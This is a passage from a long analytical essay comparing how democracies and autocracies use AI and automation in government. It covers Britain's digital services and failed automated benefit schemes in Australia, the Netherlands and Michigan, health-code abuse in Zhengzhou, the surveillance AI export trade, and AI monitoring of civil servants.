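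Public bodies also buy technology separately. Each of the 209 organizations that run England's hospitals and similar services negotiates for its own infrastructure, and more than 320 local councils make their own agreements. Public bodies pay too little to attract enough specialists, and half of the recruitment campaigns for digital staff failed in 2024. Departments then hire contractors, who cost about three times as much as a civil servant. Departments can also get money more easily for new programs than for maintaining old ones.

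Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and wrote *Recoding America* (2023), is mainly concerned with accumulated rules. She argues that American agencies keep adding requirements and rarely remove any, and that officials are safer following every procedure than making a service work. She describes a claims processor in California's unemployment office who still called himself the new guy after 17 years because learning all the rules took even longer.

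AI might help officials cope with such rules, but it may help least where the rules are most complicated or contradictory. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* tested whether language models could turn American benefit rules into software. The models did better when the rules were simple. The tests included GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models can probably handle much more complicated rules. But if two rules contradict each other, an agency still can't use a better model to determine which one lawmakers meant to keep.

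Britain has long had plans to fix these problems. The National Audit Office counted 11 digital strategies in 25 years, and Esnaashari and colleagues note that the productivity of British public services grew by only 0.2 percent a year between 1997 and 2019. In early 2026 the Institute for Government, a British think tank, praised parts of the government's latest plan but thought it fell far short of showing how to transform the state. The £45 billion estimate is therefore better understood as what Britain could gain than as a forecast.

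### Which obstacles come from democracy

Most of these obstacles could exist in any long-established bureaucracy. A country has computer systems from the 1970s because it started using computers early, whoever was in power. Low pay for specialists is a budget choice any government could make. Scattered data and poor coordination occur in autocracies too, as Beijing's dispute over the blocked storm drain showed.

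Divided authority is more closely tied to democracy. A British minister cannot simply order hundreds of elected councils to buy the same software, whereas China's central government could give cities a deadline for connecting their pollution monitors. But local officials in China undermined the monitors, so central orders do not guarantee that a reform will work. Some democracies give local governments much less independence than others do.

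Elections may also discourage maintenance, because a minister can announce a new app before the next election, while voters rarely notice that an old database still works. The British review found that leaders get little reward for making services more reliable. Autocratic officials face a similar temptation when their promotion depends on quick results, as the quick fixes in Beijing's complaint system suggest.

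Many rules exist because legislatures and courts wanted to protect people from unfair decisions, and democracies probably accumulate more of these rules than autocracies do. Removing them could make government faster without making it better. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme, for example, demanded repayment of welfare debts that people often did not owe.

The large differences between democracies suggest that democracy itself causes only part of the delay. About half of British public services have an online option, compared with 99 percent in Estonia. Estonia built its systems after leaving the Soviet Union, so it had little old technology to replace. Its agencies exchange records through a platform called X-Road, so citizens do not have to give the government the same information twice. Britain has also moved fast when departments cooperated. Its scheme for European Union citizens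 who wanted to stay after Brexit automated residency checks for more than 6 million people.

### What international rankings miss

Both democracies and autocracies can score well in rankings of digital government. In the United Nations' 2024 index, Denmark came first, Estonia second, Singapore third and Saudi Arabia sixth. But the index is a limited way to compare regimes, because it combines online services with telecommunications and education. A rich country with fast internet can therefore rank highly even if its officials often decide cases wrongly.

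Britain ranked first in the same index in 2016 and third in the OECD's Digital Government Index for 2023. The government's own review then found that many services with modern websites still depended on slow manual work, which rankings that give credit for online forms may not measure.

Evidence on AI in particular is no better for comparing regimes. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects about 200 examples of government AI, but nearly all OECD members are democracies. Examples also can't show how common AI is or how often it fails. The survey by Esnaashari and colleagues included no autocracies. South Africa had the highest use, but younger workers used AI more across the sample, and 52 percent of South African respondents were under 30, compared with 12 percent in Britain.

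A fair comparison would follow the same service in several countries. For pensions, researchers could measure how long applicants wait, how many get the right amount, and how quickly the government corrects its mistakes. Democracies publish some of these figures, but autocracies publish fewer, and outsiders often cannot check the ones they do publish. The claim that autocracies deliver better with AI is therefore currently as hard to test as the claim that democracies do.

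### Whether better digital services raise trust

None of the British or American evaluations measured whether AI made the public trust the government more. They surveyed officials and caseworkers, who were mostly pleased with their new tools. The Swiss trial measured a benefit to refugees, but they cannot vote in Swiss national elections, and most voters have probably never heard of GeoMatch. In Andhra Pradesh, recipients preferred the new payment system, but that doesn't show that they trusted the government more.

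*Why Democracy Needs to Go Digital* gives no measurements to support its claim about trust in Estonia. It does report that Estonians can see who has looked at their personal data, which could plausibly raise trust. A doctor's receptionist who read a neighbor's medical file would leave a record that the neighbor could find. Faster services alone would not give citizens this check on officials.

In Britain, satisfaction with digital public services fell from 79 to 68 percent over about a decade, even though the government launched several successful services in that time. The likely reason, according to the British review, is that people now judge public services against private ones, such as online banking. If AI improves private services faster than public ones, people may become less satisfied with their government even as its services get better.

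## Whether legal limits slow democracies or correct their mistakes

Courts, privacy laws, a free press and elections restrict what democratic governments can do with AI. Some people think these limits add to the delays caused by slow procurement and old computer systems. Others think the limits are democracy's main advantage, because they let people find and correct mistakes that would otherwise continue for years.

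Which view is right depends partly on how long mistakes would last without the limits. Suppose a government has ten systems ready to launch. Eight work well, and each would save the public €10 million a year. The other two are faulty, and each would wrongly take €30 million a year from people. If the law requires a year of testing that catches both faulty systems, the public loses €80 million because the good ones start late. If the faulty systems would otherwise have run for four years, testing prevents €240 million of harm. But if officials would have noticed the faults within a year anyway, it prevents only €60 million, and the delay costs more than it saves. (These numbers are invented.)

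We can measure error correction by how long a fault runs, how many people it harms, and whether the victims get their money back. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have all had large failures in automated systems for checking benefits, and investigators have documented them well enough for us to apply these measures.

### Robodebt in Australia

The Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records to find people who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. Officials therefore used "income averaging", which treats people as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

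A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits. Averaging would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each. The government would then accuse her of hiding income and demand repayment.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A$2,000 each.

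Finding the fault took much less time than stopping it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, noted that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about 18 months after it began, yet it continued for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that oversight agencies held several inquiries in that time and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. The government stopped relying on averaged income only in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

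In 2020 the government settled a class action and canceled the remaining averaged debts. Victims shared about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. An election then helped reopen the matter, because the incoming government had promised the royal commission during its campaign (Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The broadcaster SBS reports that the first settlement did not account for what the commission later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people. Those who asked for an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*), 13 years after the scheme began.

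### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud by parents. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames the algorithm for thousands of false accusations. But much of the damage came from the tax office's repayment rules. Between 2004 and 2019, a very small mistake could force parents to repay every euro they had ever received, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

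Dutch privacy rules did not prevent discrimination. They barred municipalities from recording a citizen's second nationality, but the tax office still ran extra checks on about 11,000 parents because they had one (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of one group of families early on. Officials regarded this as an isolated case that they had already resolved, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives). The wider scandal became public in 2018, after journalists and members of parliament kept asking about it. The inquiry concluded in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (DutchNews.nl, 2020), so the courts themselves also needed correcting.

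Repayment has been generous but slow. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) records 69,577 applicants by the end of 2025. The ministry had recognized 43,753 of them as victims and paid nearly all of these at least €30,000. About 8,700 objections to its decisions were still open.

Many of those payments may have gone to the wrong people. Citing interviews and internal documents, the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 recipients were not really victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). The government had assumed that the tax office stopped these parents' benefits without a warning letter. Records showed that many had received one, but the responsible politicians would not let officials use the records for fear of seeming to treat parents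 unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

If NRC is right, the government spent at least €600 million on people it had not wronged in this way, and the number of real victims is closer to 24,000 than 44,000. But stricter checks would have had a drawback too. About 14,740 of the parents the ministry eventually recognized had not passed its first, quicker test.

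### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and impose penalties. The agency made the same kind of mistake as Robodebt by averaging wages over a three-month quarter. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes to averaging 72 percent of the fraud findings that the agency had overturned so far that year.

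The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 findings that people had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. Findings that an investigator had also examined were wrong less often, but still almost half the time. The 93 percent error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases. Most people the agency cleared had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so the fraud accusations against them were false.

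Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that claimants' lawyers discovered the state could not produce evidence for its accusations. A local television station investigated, and Congressman Sander Levin told its reporters that they had "helped to unearth this" (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). Levin also pressed for a review of every case, and the US Department of Labor prohibited the averaging.

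The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. A class action ended in January 2024, after almost nine years, with $20 million for about 3,200 people, Bridge Michigan reports. So few of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system had falsely accused were included partly because a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court reduced the number who could claim, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

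### How well the safeguards worked

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the fault ran | More than 4 years | Up to 15 years | Almost 2 years |
| People harmed | More than 400,000 | About 24,000 to 44,000 | About 40,000 |
| Repayment | Refunds, canceled debts and A$587 million in compensation | At least €30,000 each for 43,301 people | $20.8 million in refunds, plus $20 million for about 3,200 people |

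These democracies were much better at paying for their mistakes than at stopping them. In the hypothetical example, a year of testing was worthwhile if faulty systems would otherwise run for more than 16 months, and all three real systems ran longer than that. The press and the victims could publicize a fault but not order anyone to fix it. In Australia, getting it fixed took a court with power over the whole scheme.

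These systems mostly used simple automated rules, not modern AI. A clerk could have found the mistake in Robodebt by checking a few cases by hand. Mistakes may take longer to find in a system that learns its rules from data, because nobody can read those rules in a manual. Democracies may therefore correct errors in modern AI more slowly than these cases suggest, unless they test it better before using it.

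### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

In China's best-known case, officials deliberately misused health codes by giving red ones to bank depositors in Henan. Four rural banks froze withdrawals in April 2022, and the codes turned red in June, when depositors traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. The depositors who spoke to Luo (2022) would not give their names for fear of reprisals.

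Depositors complained online and to journalists, and state media joined the criticism. According to Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes*, local governments ran the codes, and an official with someone's identity or phone number might be able to change the color of that person's code. One depositor's code turned green again on the day of the heaviest news coverage. The city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation that week and announced punishments the following week.

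Inspectors found that officials had given red health codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom only 446 were in Zhengzhou (Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*). A department head in the city's epidemic prevention office lost his job and his party post, and his deputy was demoted. The inspectors disciplined three others, including the head of a "stability maintenance" department, whose involvement suggests the aim was to prevent protest.

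Zhengzhou responded within weeks, whereas Australia took years. But the inspectors did not explain how officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers, and the punishments were internal party discipline, which did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

In early July, at least nine depositors' codes turned red again, just as hundreds were planning another trip to the city. Some codes turned green as soon as their owners called Zhengzhou's hotline. The city blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). That Sunday, police forced demonstrators onto buses and plainclothes men beat them. The next day, regulators announced the first repayments, for people with up to 50,000 yuan in the banks (Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022)). The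 depositors seem to have recovered money by protesting rather than by enforcing a legal right.

Caixin Global's *Henan resident sues health authorities alleging health code abuse* (2022) reports that a Zhengzhou resident sued the provincial health authority because her health code had turned yellow and kept her from a hearing about the demolition of her house. Chinese courts review many routine decisions by officials, but that is little help to someone whose health code keeps her out of court.

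### Failures that stay hidden

We can't tell from these cases which kind of government makes fewer mistakes, because we know only about the failures that somebody exposed. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have 20 serious failures. Journalists and courts expose 15 in the democracy but only 3 in the autocracy. Anyone who counted scandals would think the democracy was five times worse. (These numbers are invented.)

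The three known failures would probably not be typical, either. A central government has less reason to suppress news about local officials who disobeyed it than news about its own policies, and it can punish those officials quickly. The exposed cases could therefore make the autocracy look better at correcting mistakes than it is. Officials also hide failures from their superiors. After the 2021 floods in Henan, government investigators found that officials had withheld reports of up to 139 people dead or missing, and Zhengzhou's party secretary lost his post.

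### Comparing six systems across regimes

A fairer comparison would start with AI systems instead of scandals. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems used for policing, welfare, transport and war:

- **Flock Safety**, a private network of license plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities
- **Live facial recognition vans**, which 13 British police forces use to find suspects
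- **SlimmeCheck**, which Amsterdam built to find welfare fraud
- **Lavender**, which the Israeli military used to recommend people as targets in Gaza
- **IJOP**, a police platform in Xinjiang that combines data about residents
- **Sfera**, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro

Using public documents and news investigations, the researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to testing, oversight and current use. They looked for features that could help a government weaken oversight, repress people in advance or exclude minorities, and expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. Instead, they found six patterns that did not closely match regime type. The table gives examples of each.

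| Pattern | In democracies | In autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on automation | Lavender | None listed |
| Combining data on a large scale | Flock, British vans | IJOP, Sfera |
| Drawing on administrative or military systems | British vans, Lavender | IJOP, Sfera |
| Gaps in oversight and regulation | Flock, British vans | Sfera |
| Users ignoring safeguards | Flock, Lavender | None listed |
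| Harm to protected groups | SlimmeCheck | IJOP |

The study classes Israel as a democracy, but the people Lavender selected lived in Gaza and could not vote in Israeli elections. Democratic accountability does little to protect people outside the electorate. Investigative journalists reported that Israeli analysts spent only about 20 seconds checking each target, though the military maintained that analysts verified targets properly.

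The table shows where a pattern occurred but not how severe it was. For example, both SlimmeCheck and IJOP count as harming a protected group. SlimmeCheck's developers found during testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens, whereas IJOP targeted Uyghurs on purpose and helped the authorities detain them on a huge scale. The gaps in the autocracies' column may also reflect missing information, since outsiders know less about safeguards in Russia and China and whether officials ignore them.

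The study is strong evidence against the view that elections and courts automatically keep government AI safe. It is much weaker evidence that safeguards make no difference, because Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that might prevent it to later research. They also examined only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed, so they could not measure how common each pattern is.

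SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six that officials formally shut down. Amsterdam published its test results, audited the system for bias and ended it after finding that it performed worse than the existing method. This is one case, but it went far better than the Dutch childcare scandal because the city found the problem during a trial rather than after 15 years.

### Whether the law restrains government AI in practice

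Police in Britain could deploy facial recognition vans widely without a law written for them. Sania and colleagues describe a patchwork of recommendations that leaves individual forces a lot of discretion over when to use the vans. Outside auditors raised this concern in 2019, and police use was still expanding in 2025.

Some U.S. states restrict the sharing of license plate data, but investigations in 2025 found that federal agencies could get around these laws by asking local police informally. Officers have to record a reason for each search of Flock's network of license plate cameras, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Thousands of police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations use the cameras, so it is often unclear who is responsible for stopping misuse.

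The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act exempts national security, but Russia's 2022 law on biometric data has a much wider exemption that includes ordinary law enforcement. By that year, Russian police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

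The AI Act might not have helped Robodebt's victims even if it had applied to their government. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt's income averaging did. The victims would still have had to rely on ordinary welfare law and a court willing to enforce it.

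## Weak democracies and states that buy surveillance from abroad

Even a good law on government AI protects people only if courts enforce it and officials obey it. Many countries hold real elections but have courts that defer to the president and police who take political orders. AI may change politics most in these countries, because a leader who wants to weaken democracy there meets less resistance than in a strong democracy and has more to gain than an autocrat who already controls nearly everything.

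### Why the middle may change most

New surveillance tools could affect who governs in a weak democracy, where the opposition could win the next election and little stops the government from spying on it. Finding one journalist's source or following a few opposition organizers could be enough. By contrast, courts, opponents and journalists already restrain the government in a strong democracy, and the ruler of a settled autocracy has usually already jailed or frightened his serious rivals.

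About twenty years ago, the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed a "J-curve" of political stability, which he restates in *Can democracy survive AI?* in the Nepali Times. He argues that established democracies stay stable through openness and established autocracies through tight control, while the countries in between are the most likely to break down in a crisis. In a version of the essay in the Dhaka Courier, he predicts that AI will make both very open and very closed societies more fragile, and that autocracies may harden later, once a few people control the most advanced models. If he is right, the fragility of the countries in between will be less unusual at first.

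A fragile country can also move toward either democracy or autocracy. The J-curve is a reason to expect large changes in weak democracies, but it isn't evidence that AI will push them toward autocracy. The direction depends on whether AI helps the government more than it helps the opposition.

### Buying what China built over decades

Carrozza and colleagues, the skeptics at PRIO, think AI does help governments more in countries already becoming autocratic. China added its digital tools to a dense network of neighborhood committees, local party officials, community police stations and surveillance operatives. Most other governments have nothing similar and would need decades to build it, but a company can now sell them facial recognition as part of a ready-to-use "safe city" package.

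Governments with different ideologies buy surveillance systems from abroad. Myanmar's military junta has an obvious use for them, but governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have also been interested. Carrozza and colleagues think the leaders of these governments all want more control, whether they call it security, public order or modernization.

They also point out that a system can outlast the government that bought it. Once engineers have connected cameras to a national identity database, removing them is technically and politically difficult. A government might buy cameras to catch car thieves and then lose an election to someone who wants to use the cameras against critics. This matters in weak democracies because leaders who dismantle democratic institutions usually come to power by winning elections.

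The argument depends on the equipment being useful without the people. Evidence from China can't show whether it is, because Chinese police have both. *AI-tocracy* found that facial recognition helped Chinese police limit unrest, but it might not help a police force without a similar network. Even in China, the deterrent effect of new surveillance faded as the public got used to it, and it might fade faster in a country whose police seldom act on what the cameras record.

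Reports from Africa suggest that some buyers need help using surveillance systems. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that technicians from Huawei, the Chinese company that supplies many of these systems, had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. If the report is right, a supplier can provide some of the skill that a buyer lacks.

How much a government needs its own network also depends on what it wants to do. Suppose police have enough officers to question or harass 200 people a year, and they know of 50 opposition organizers. New software then identifies 5,000 people who have attended opposition rallies. The police can still deal with only 200 of them, which is too few to frighten a large city. But if the main opposition party has 150 organizers, 200 is enough to cripple it. (These numbers are invented.)

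Purchased surveillance is therefore probably a poor substitute for China's system if the aim is to control a whole population, but it may work much better for an elected leader who only needs to weaken his rivals before the next vote. This is also why Carrozza and colleagues can doubt that AI has perfected control in China and still worry about weaker states that have only part of China's equipment.

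### Who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

The best data on this trade come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched for other deals by the companies in that report and nearly 2,900 more. For the 100 largest economies, they found 1,488 deals between 2008 and 2021. China made 238 of these, with 83 countries, and the United States made 211, with 57 countries.

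The table gives the average number of deals per buying country. "Strong" democracies are those that score at least 7 on the Polity scale, an older measure of regime type that runs from −10 to 10.

| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Any country | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies, mostly because strong democracies are richer. But China supplied about a quarter of what weak democracies and autocracies bought, compared with about a tenth of what strong democracies bought.

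Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology, to allow for differences in wealth and in trade generally. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy, with a margin of error from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such difference. China was about equally likely to sell the other products to either group, and surveillance AI was the only one of the advanced technologies that it sold disproportionately to less democratic countries.

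It isn't clear why these countries prefer Chinese systems. Chinese aid does not explain it, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have limited their own sales, but those limits don't fully explain the preference, because a weaker version of the pattern appears in deals made before the first company acted in 2018. Chinese systems may be cheaper or better suited to political control, and the Chinese government may subsidize them. *AI-tocracy* found that police contracts at home also made Chinese facial recognition companies more likely to export.

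Governments that buy surveillance technology do not necessarily use it for repression. The deals include a "safe city" system that Huawei supplied to Laos, but also an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The data come largely from companies' own announcements, so they miss sales that both buyer and seller kept secret.

### What happened to the buyers

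The timing of the purchases is better evidence of their purpose. When unrest in a weak democracy or autocracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying surveillance AI from China that year rose by about 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 points after adjusting for each country's trend over time. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest rose. The estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error extends to about zero.

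But several comparisons make the result more convincing. Unrest did not lead strong democracies to buy more Chinese surveillance AI, or weak democracies and autocracies to buy more from the United States. Weak democracies' and autocracies' imports of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern as their imports of surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in their roads and buildings did not. We would expect this if governments facing unrest were looking for tools of control.

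Beraja and colleagues then examined election quality, using an index that covers whether the opposition could run without harassment, whether the media were biased, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors were present. They compared each country's score in 2005–2007 with its score around 2020. The table shows how the change differed for countries that had bought one standard deviation more surveillance AI during periods of high unrest.

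| Buyers | Seller | Difference in the index | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak democracies and autocracies | China | −0.56 | −0.97 to −0.15 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | United States | −0.67 | −1.38 to 0.03 |
| Strong democracies | China | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

For scale, the index averages 0.3 in strong democracies and −0.4 in the other group. The decline associated with Chinese systems remains after adjusting for unrest, trade and income, but the small improvement in strong democracies does not, so there is no clear evidence that their elections changed.

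These figures don't show that the technology damaged elections. Beraja and colleagues think governments' efforts to tighten control may have caused both the purchases and the decline. A president who has decided to harass the opposition may buy cameras and close newspapers in the same year, but he might have closed the newspapers even without the cameras. The similar figure for American systems, although less certain, fits this explanation because it suggests the buyer's intentions mattered more than who the seller was. Better evidence would come from governments that wanted such a system but could not get one, for example because the supplier stopped exporting.

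The study also groups weak democracies with outright dictatorships, so its results don't show directly which changed more. Countries that hold no elections already have the lowest possible score on the index, so the declines must come from countries that held some kind of election. But those include autocracies with unfair elections as well as weak democracies.

Only 1 of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that had bought more Chinese AI than most during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. If chance alone had decided which six of the 44 countries became consolidated democracies, there would be about an 11 percent chance that the heavier buyers included no more than one of them.

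### Whether technology helps rulers more than their opponents

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, argue that AI helps rulers more than it helps protesters and opposition parties, who can also use it. They present evidence that advances in AI and in information and communications technology have held back democracy in many countries over the previous ten years.

Their explanation is "technology complementarity". Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful. AI becomes more useful with more data, and a government has tax files, identity photographs and hospital records that a civil society group will never see. Suppose a government and a protest movement start with equal influence, which we can call 10 units each. They both get the same AI system, which adds 2 units for every large database its owner can use. If the government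 has five such databases and the movement has one, the government now has 20 units and the movement has 12. Equal access to AI has made them unequal. (This is a much simpler calculation than the one in the paper.)

*Why does AI hinder democratization?* also proves mathematically that if AI and ICT complement the ruler's resources more than civil society's, advances in them give rulers in autocracies and fragile democracies better control over civil society, and democracy erodes. The assumption that these technologies complement the ruler's resources more still needs evidence.

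Experiments with Chinese censorship software suggest that repression makes some of a ruler's data less reliable, because frightened people stop writing what they think. This problem should affect administrative records much less, since fear does not change a person's face or tax number. A strong democracy can also weaken the ruler's advantage by forbidding agencies to pool their records or requiring them to publish data that journalists and campaigners can use.

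The statistical evidence is hard to interpret. AI and ICT advanced almost everywhere during a decade when democracy was declining in many countries, so the two trends would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Governments that are becoming more autocratic may also spend more on digital technology, in which case the loss of democracy would come first. Treating AI and ICT together also makes it impossible to separate the effect of facial recognition from that of smartphones and social media.

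Chehoudi's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* addresses part of this problem. It covers 72 countries that published national AI strategies between 2010 and 2023. Its two-way fixed effects model controls for lasting differences between countries, such as Norway always being more democratic than Russia, and for changes that affect all countries in the same year. The model then tests whether a country's democracy score falls relative to other countries' scores when its AI development rises faster than theirs.

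Chehoudi found that more AI development was associated with less democracy. The method rules out a worldwide trend as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that leaders who are dismantling democracy also invest in AI. The study also leaves out countries with no AI strategy, which probably include many of the poorest buyers of ready-made systems. Chehoudi suggests that countries with well-established parliamentary systems may manage the risks better than those with presidential ones. In Hungary, which has a parliamentary system, one party with a large majority was still able to weaken the courts and the press.

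### Digital repression since 2021

The trade data end in 2021, before language models spread. For later years, Joshi (2026), writing with Feldstein in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, reports scores for digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The number of countries scoring above the mean rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, and the mean itself rose by about a third, from 0.12 to 0.16.

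The rise in the mean is more useful than the number of countries above it, which would stay at 86 if every government became more repressive by the same amount. Repression intensified in China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, but it also increased in countries that had historically scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Italy still scores far below China, but strong institutions have not kept digital repression from growing, and the lack of a decline in strong democracies before 2021 may not be a good guide to what has happened since.

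Joshi and Feldstein think the spread of AI is a big part of the reason. In 2021, mainly a few repressive states used it. Now AI agents can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than people can, and falling prices have put such tools within reach of governments with little money or expertise. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because a government can shut down the internet without AI, and an elected leader who has turned against the courts would probably censor more whatever tools he had.

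They also describe three countries where digital technology helped remove leaders. In Hungary, one of the best-known cases of democratic backsliding, people exposed official corruption and reached voters outside the state-controlled media, which helped defeat a powerful incumbent at the polls. In Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, young protesters used smartphones and social media to mobilize people against nepotism and self-dealing, and forced their leaders from office.

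These cases are good evidence that governments of this kind can still fall, and that citizens also gain something from technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because smartphones and social media are mostly information and communications technology, which opposition movements have used since before the Arab Spring. Joshi and Feldstein also chose these countries because their leaders lost. Before concluding that governments and citizens gain equally, we would need to know how often similar movements failed and whether surveillance helped to defeat them.

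### Civil servants as a check on elected leaders

A leader who weakens democracy also needs his own officials to cooperate. They can delay an improper order, leak it to a newspaper or refuse to carry it out. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa argues that this partial independence is a neglected protection for democracy, and that it exists because of a principal-agent problem, in which politicians cannot fully observe what officials think or do.

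AI could remove this protection by combining records once kept in separate systems. Suppose someone leaks a memo that 200 officials have opened. Investigators could not easily question them all, and most would say nothing. But software could check their printer logs, door passes and work phone records, and find that only three of them had printed the memo and called an unfamiliar number that week. Even if the software were inaccurate, officials might stop leaking if they believed it would identify them.

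Weak democracies are especially exposed to leaders who use files on officials to pressure them, because a civil servant fired for refusing an illegal order may have no independent court to reinstate her. Combining scattered records would help a government deliver benefits efficiently, but it would also make it easier for a leader to compile those files.

One objection to Nagawa's argument is that voters did not elect civil servants. If officials delay a lawful policy because they dislike it, they are frustrating democracy, and an elected minister has good reason to want to know. The argument is strongest when officials resist abuses of power. Software that measured only how quickly officials carried out orders could not distinguish that resistance from ordinary obstruction, and a leader might not want software that could.

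In the United States, an elected government has recently shown interest in its officials' loyalty. The Trump administration had federal job applicants answer a question about how they would advance the president's agenda and policies. In September 2026 a federal judge put the question on hold, according to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026). OPM is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

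Two weeks earlier, OPM had made it easier for agencies to use AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the agency thought software that helps evaluate applicants probably did not need the extra checks that apply to riskier uses. These were separate policies, so the case documents political screening and not AI monitoring of officials. But the two are close, because a language model could rank every applicant's answer by enthusiasm in an afternoon, without the large staff needed to read them by hand. The case also involved a judge who was willing to stop the government, which a weak democracy may lack.

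Defenders of monitoring reply that officials hide corruption as well as acts of conscience. China's "Zero Trust" system caught thousands of corrupt officials before local governments resisted it, and a weak democracy with the same tool might stop ministers from stealing from its hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence and Corruption*, a study of the health sector, reports the argument that AI is impartial and that removing people from the process reduces the influence of vested interests. It also reports the critics' answer that governments in countries with a weak rule of law can use such tools against opposition figures while protecting their allies.

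Accurate software would not prevent this kind of abuse. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 corrupt officials, of whom 50 support the president and 50 oppose him. If he prosecutes only his opponents, every conviction may be deserved, but he will have removed 50 critics and shown the other 50 that their safety depends on loyalty. The result depends less on the software than on who receives its findings. Nagawa wants new legal protections for civil servants' independence, and one option would be to send the findings to an independent auditor as well as to the government. But this would not constrain a president who has already put his own supporters in charge of the audit office.

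## Governments that need their citizens less

Civil servants can restrain a ruler because he needs them to carry out his orders. He also needs the much larger group of people who pay taxes, work and fight in wars. Some writers think this dependence on citizens helps explain why democracy exists, and that AI could end it.

### Why rulers shared power

In the bargaining account of democracy, elites agreed to let poor people vote, even though poor voters could then tax the rich, because elites got something in return. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on what elites wanted, which was mainly soldiers, money and educated workers.

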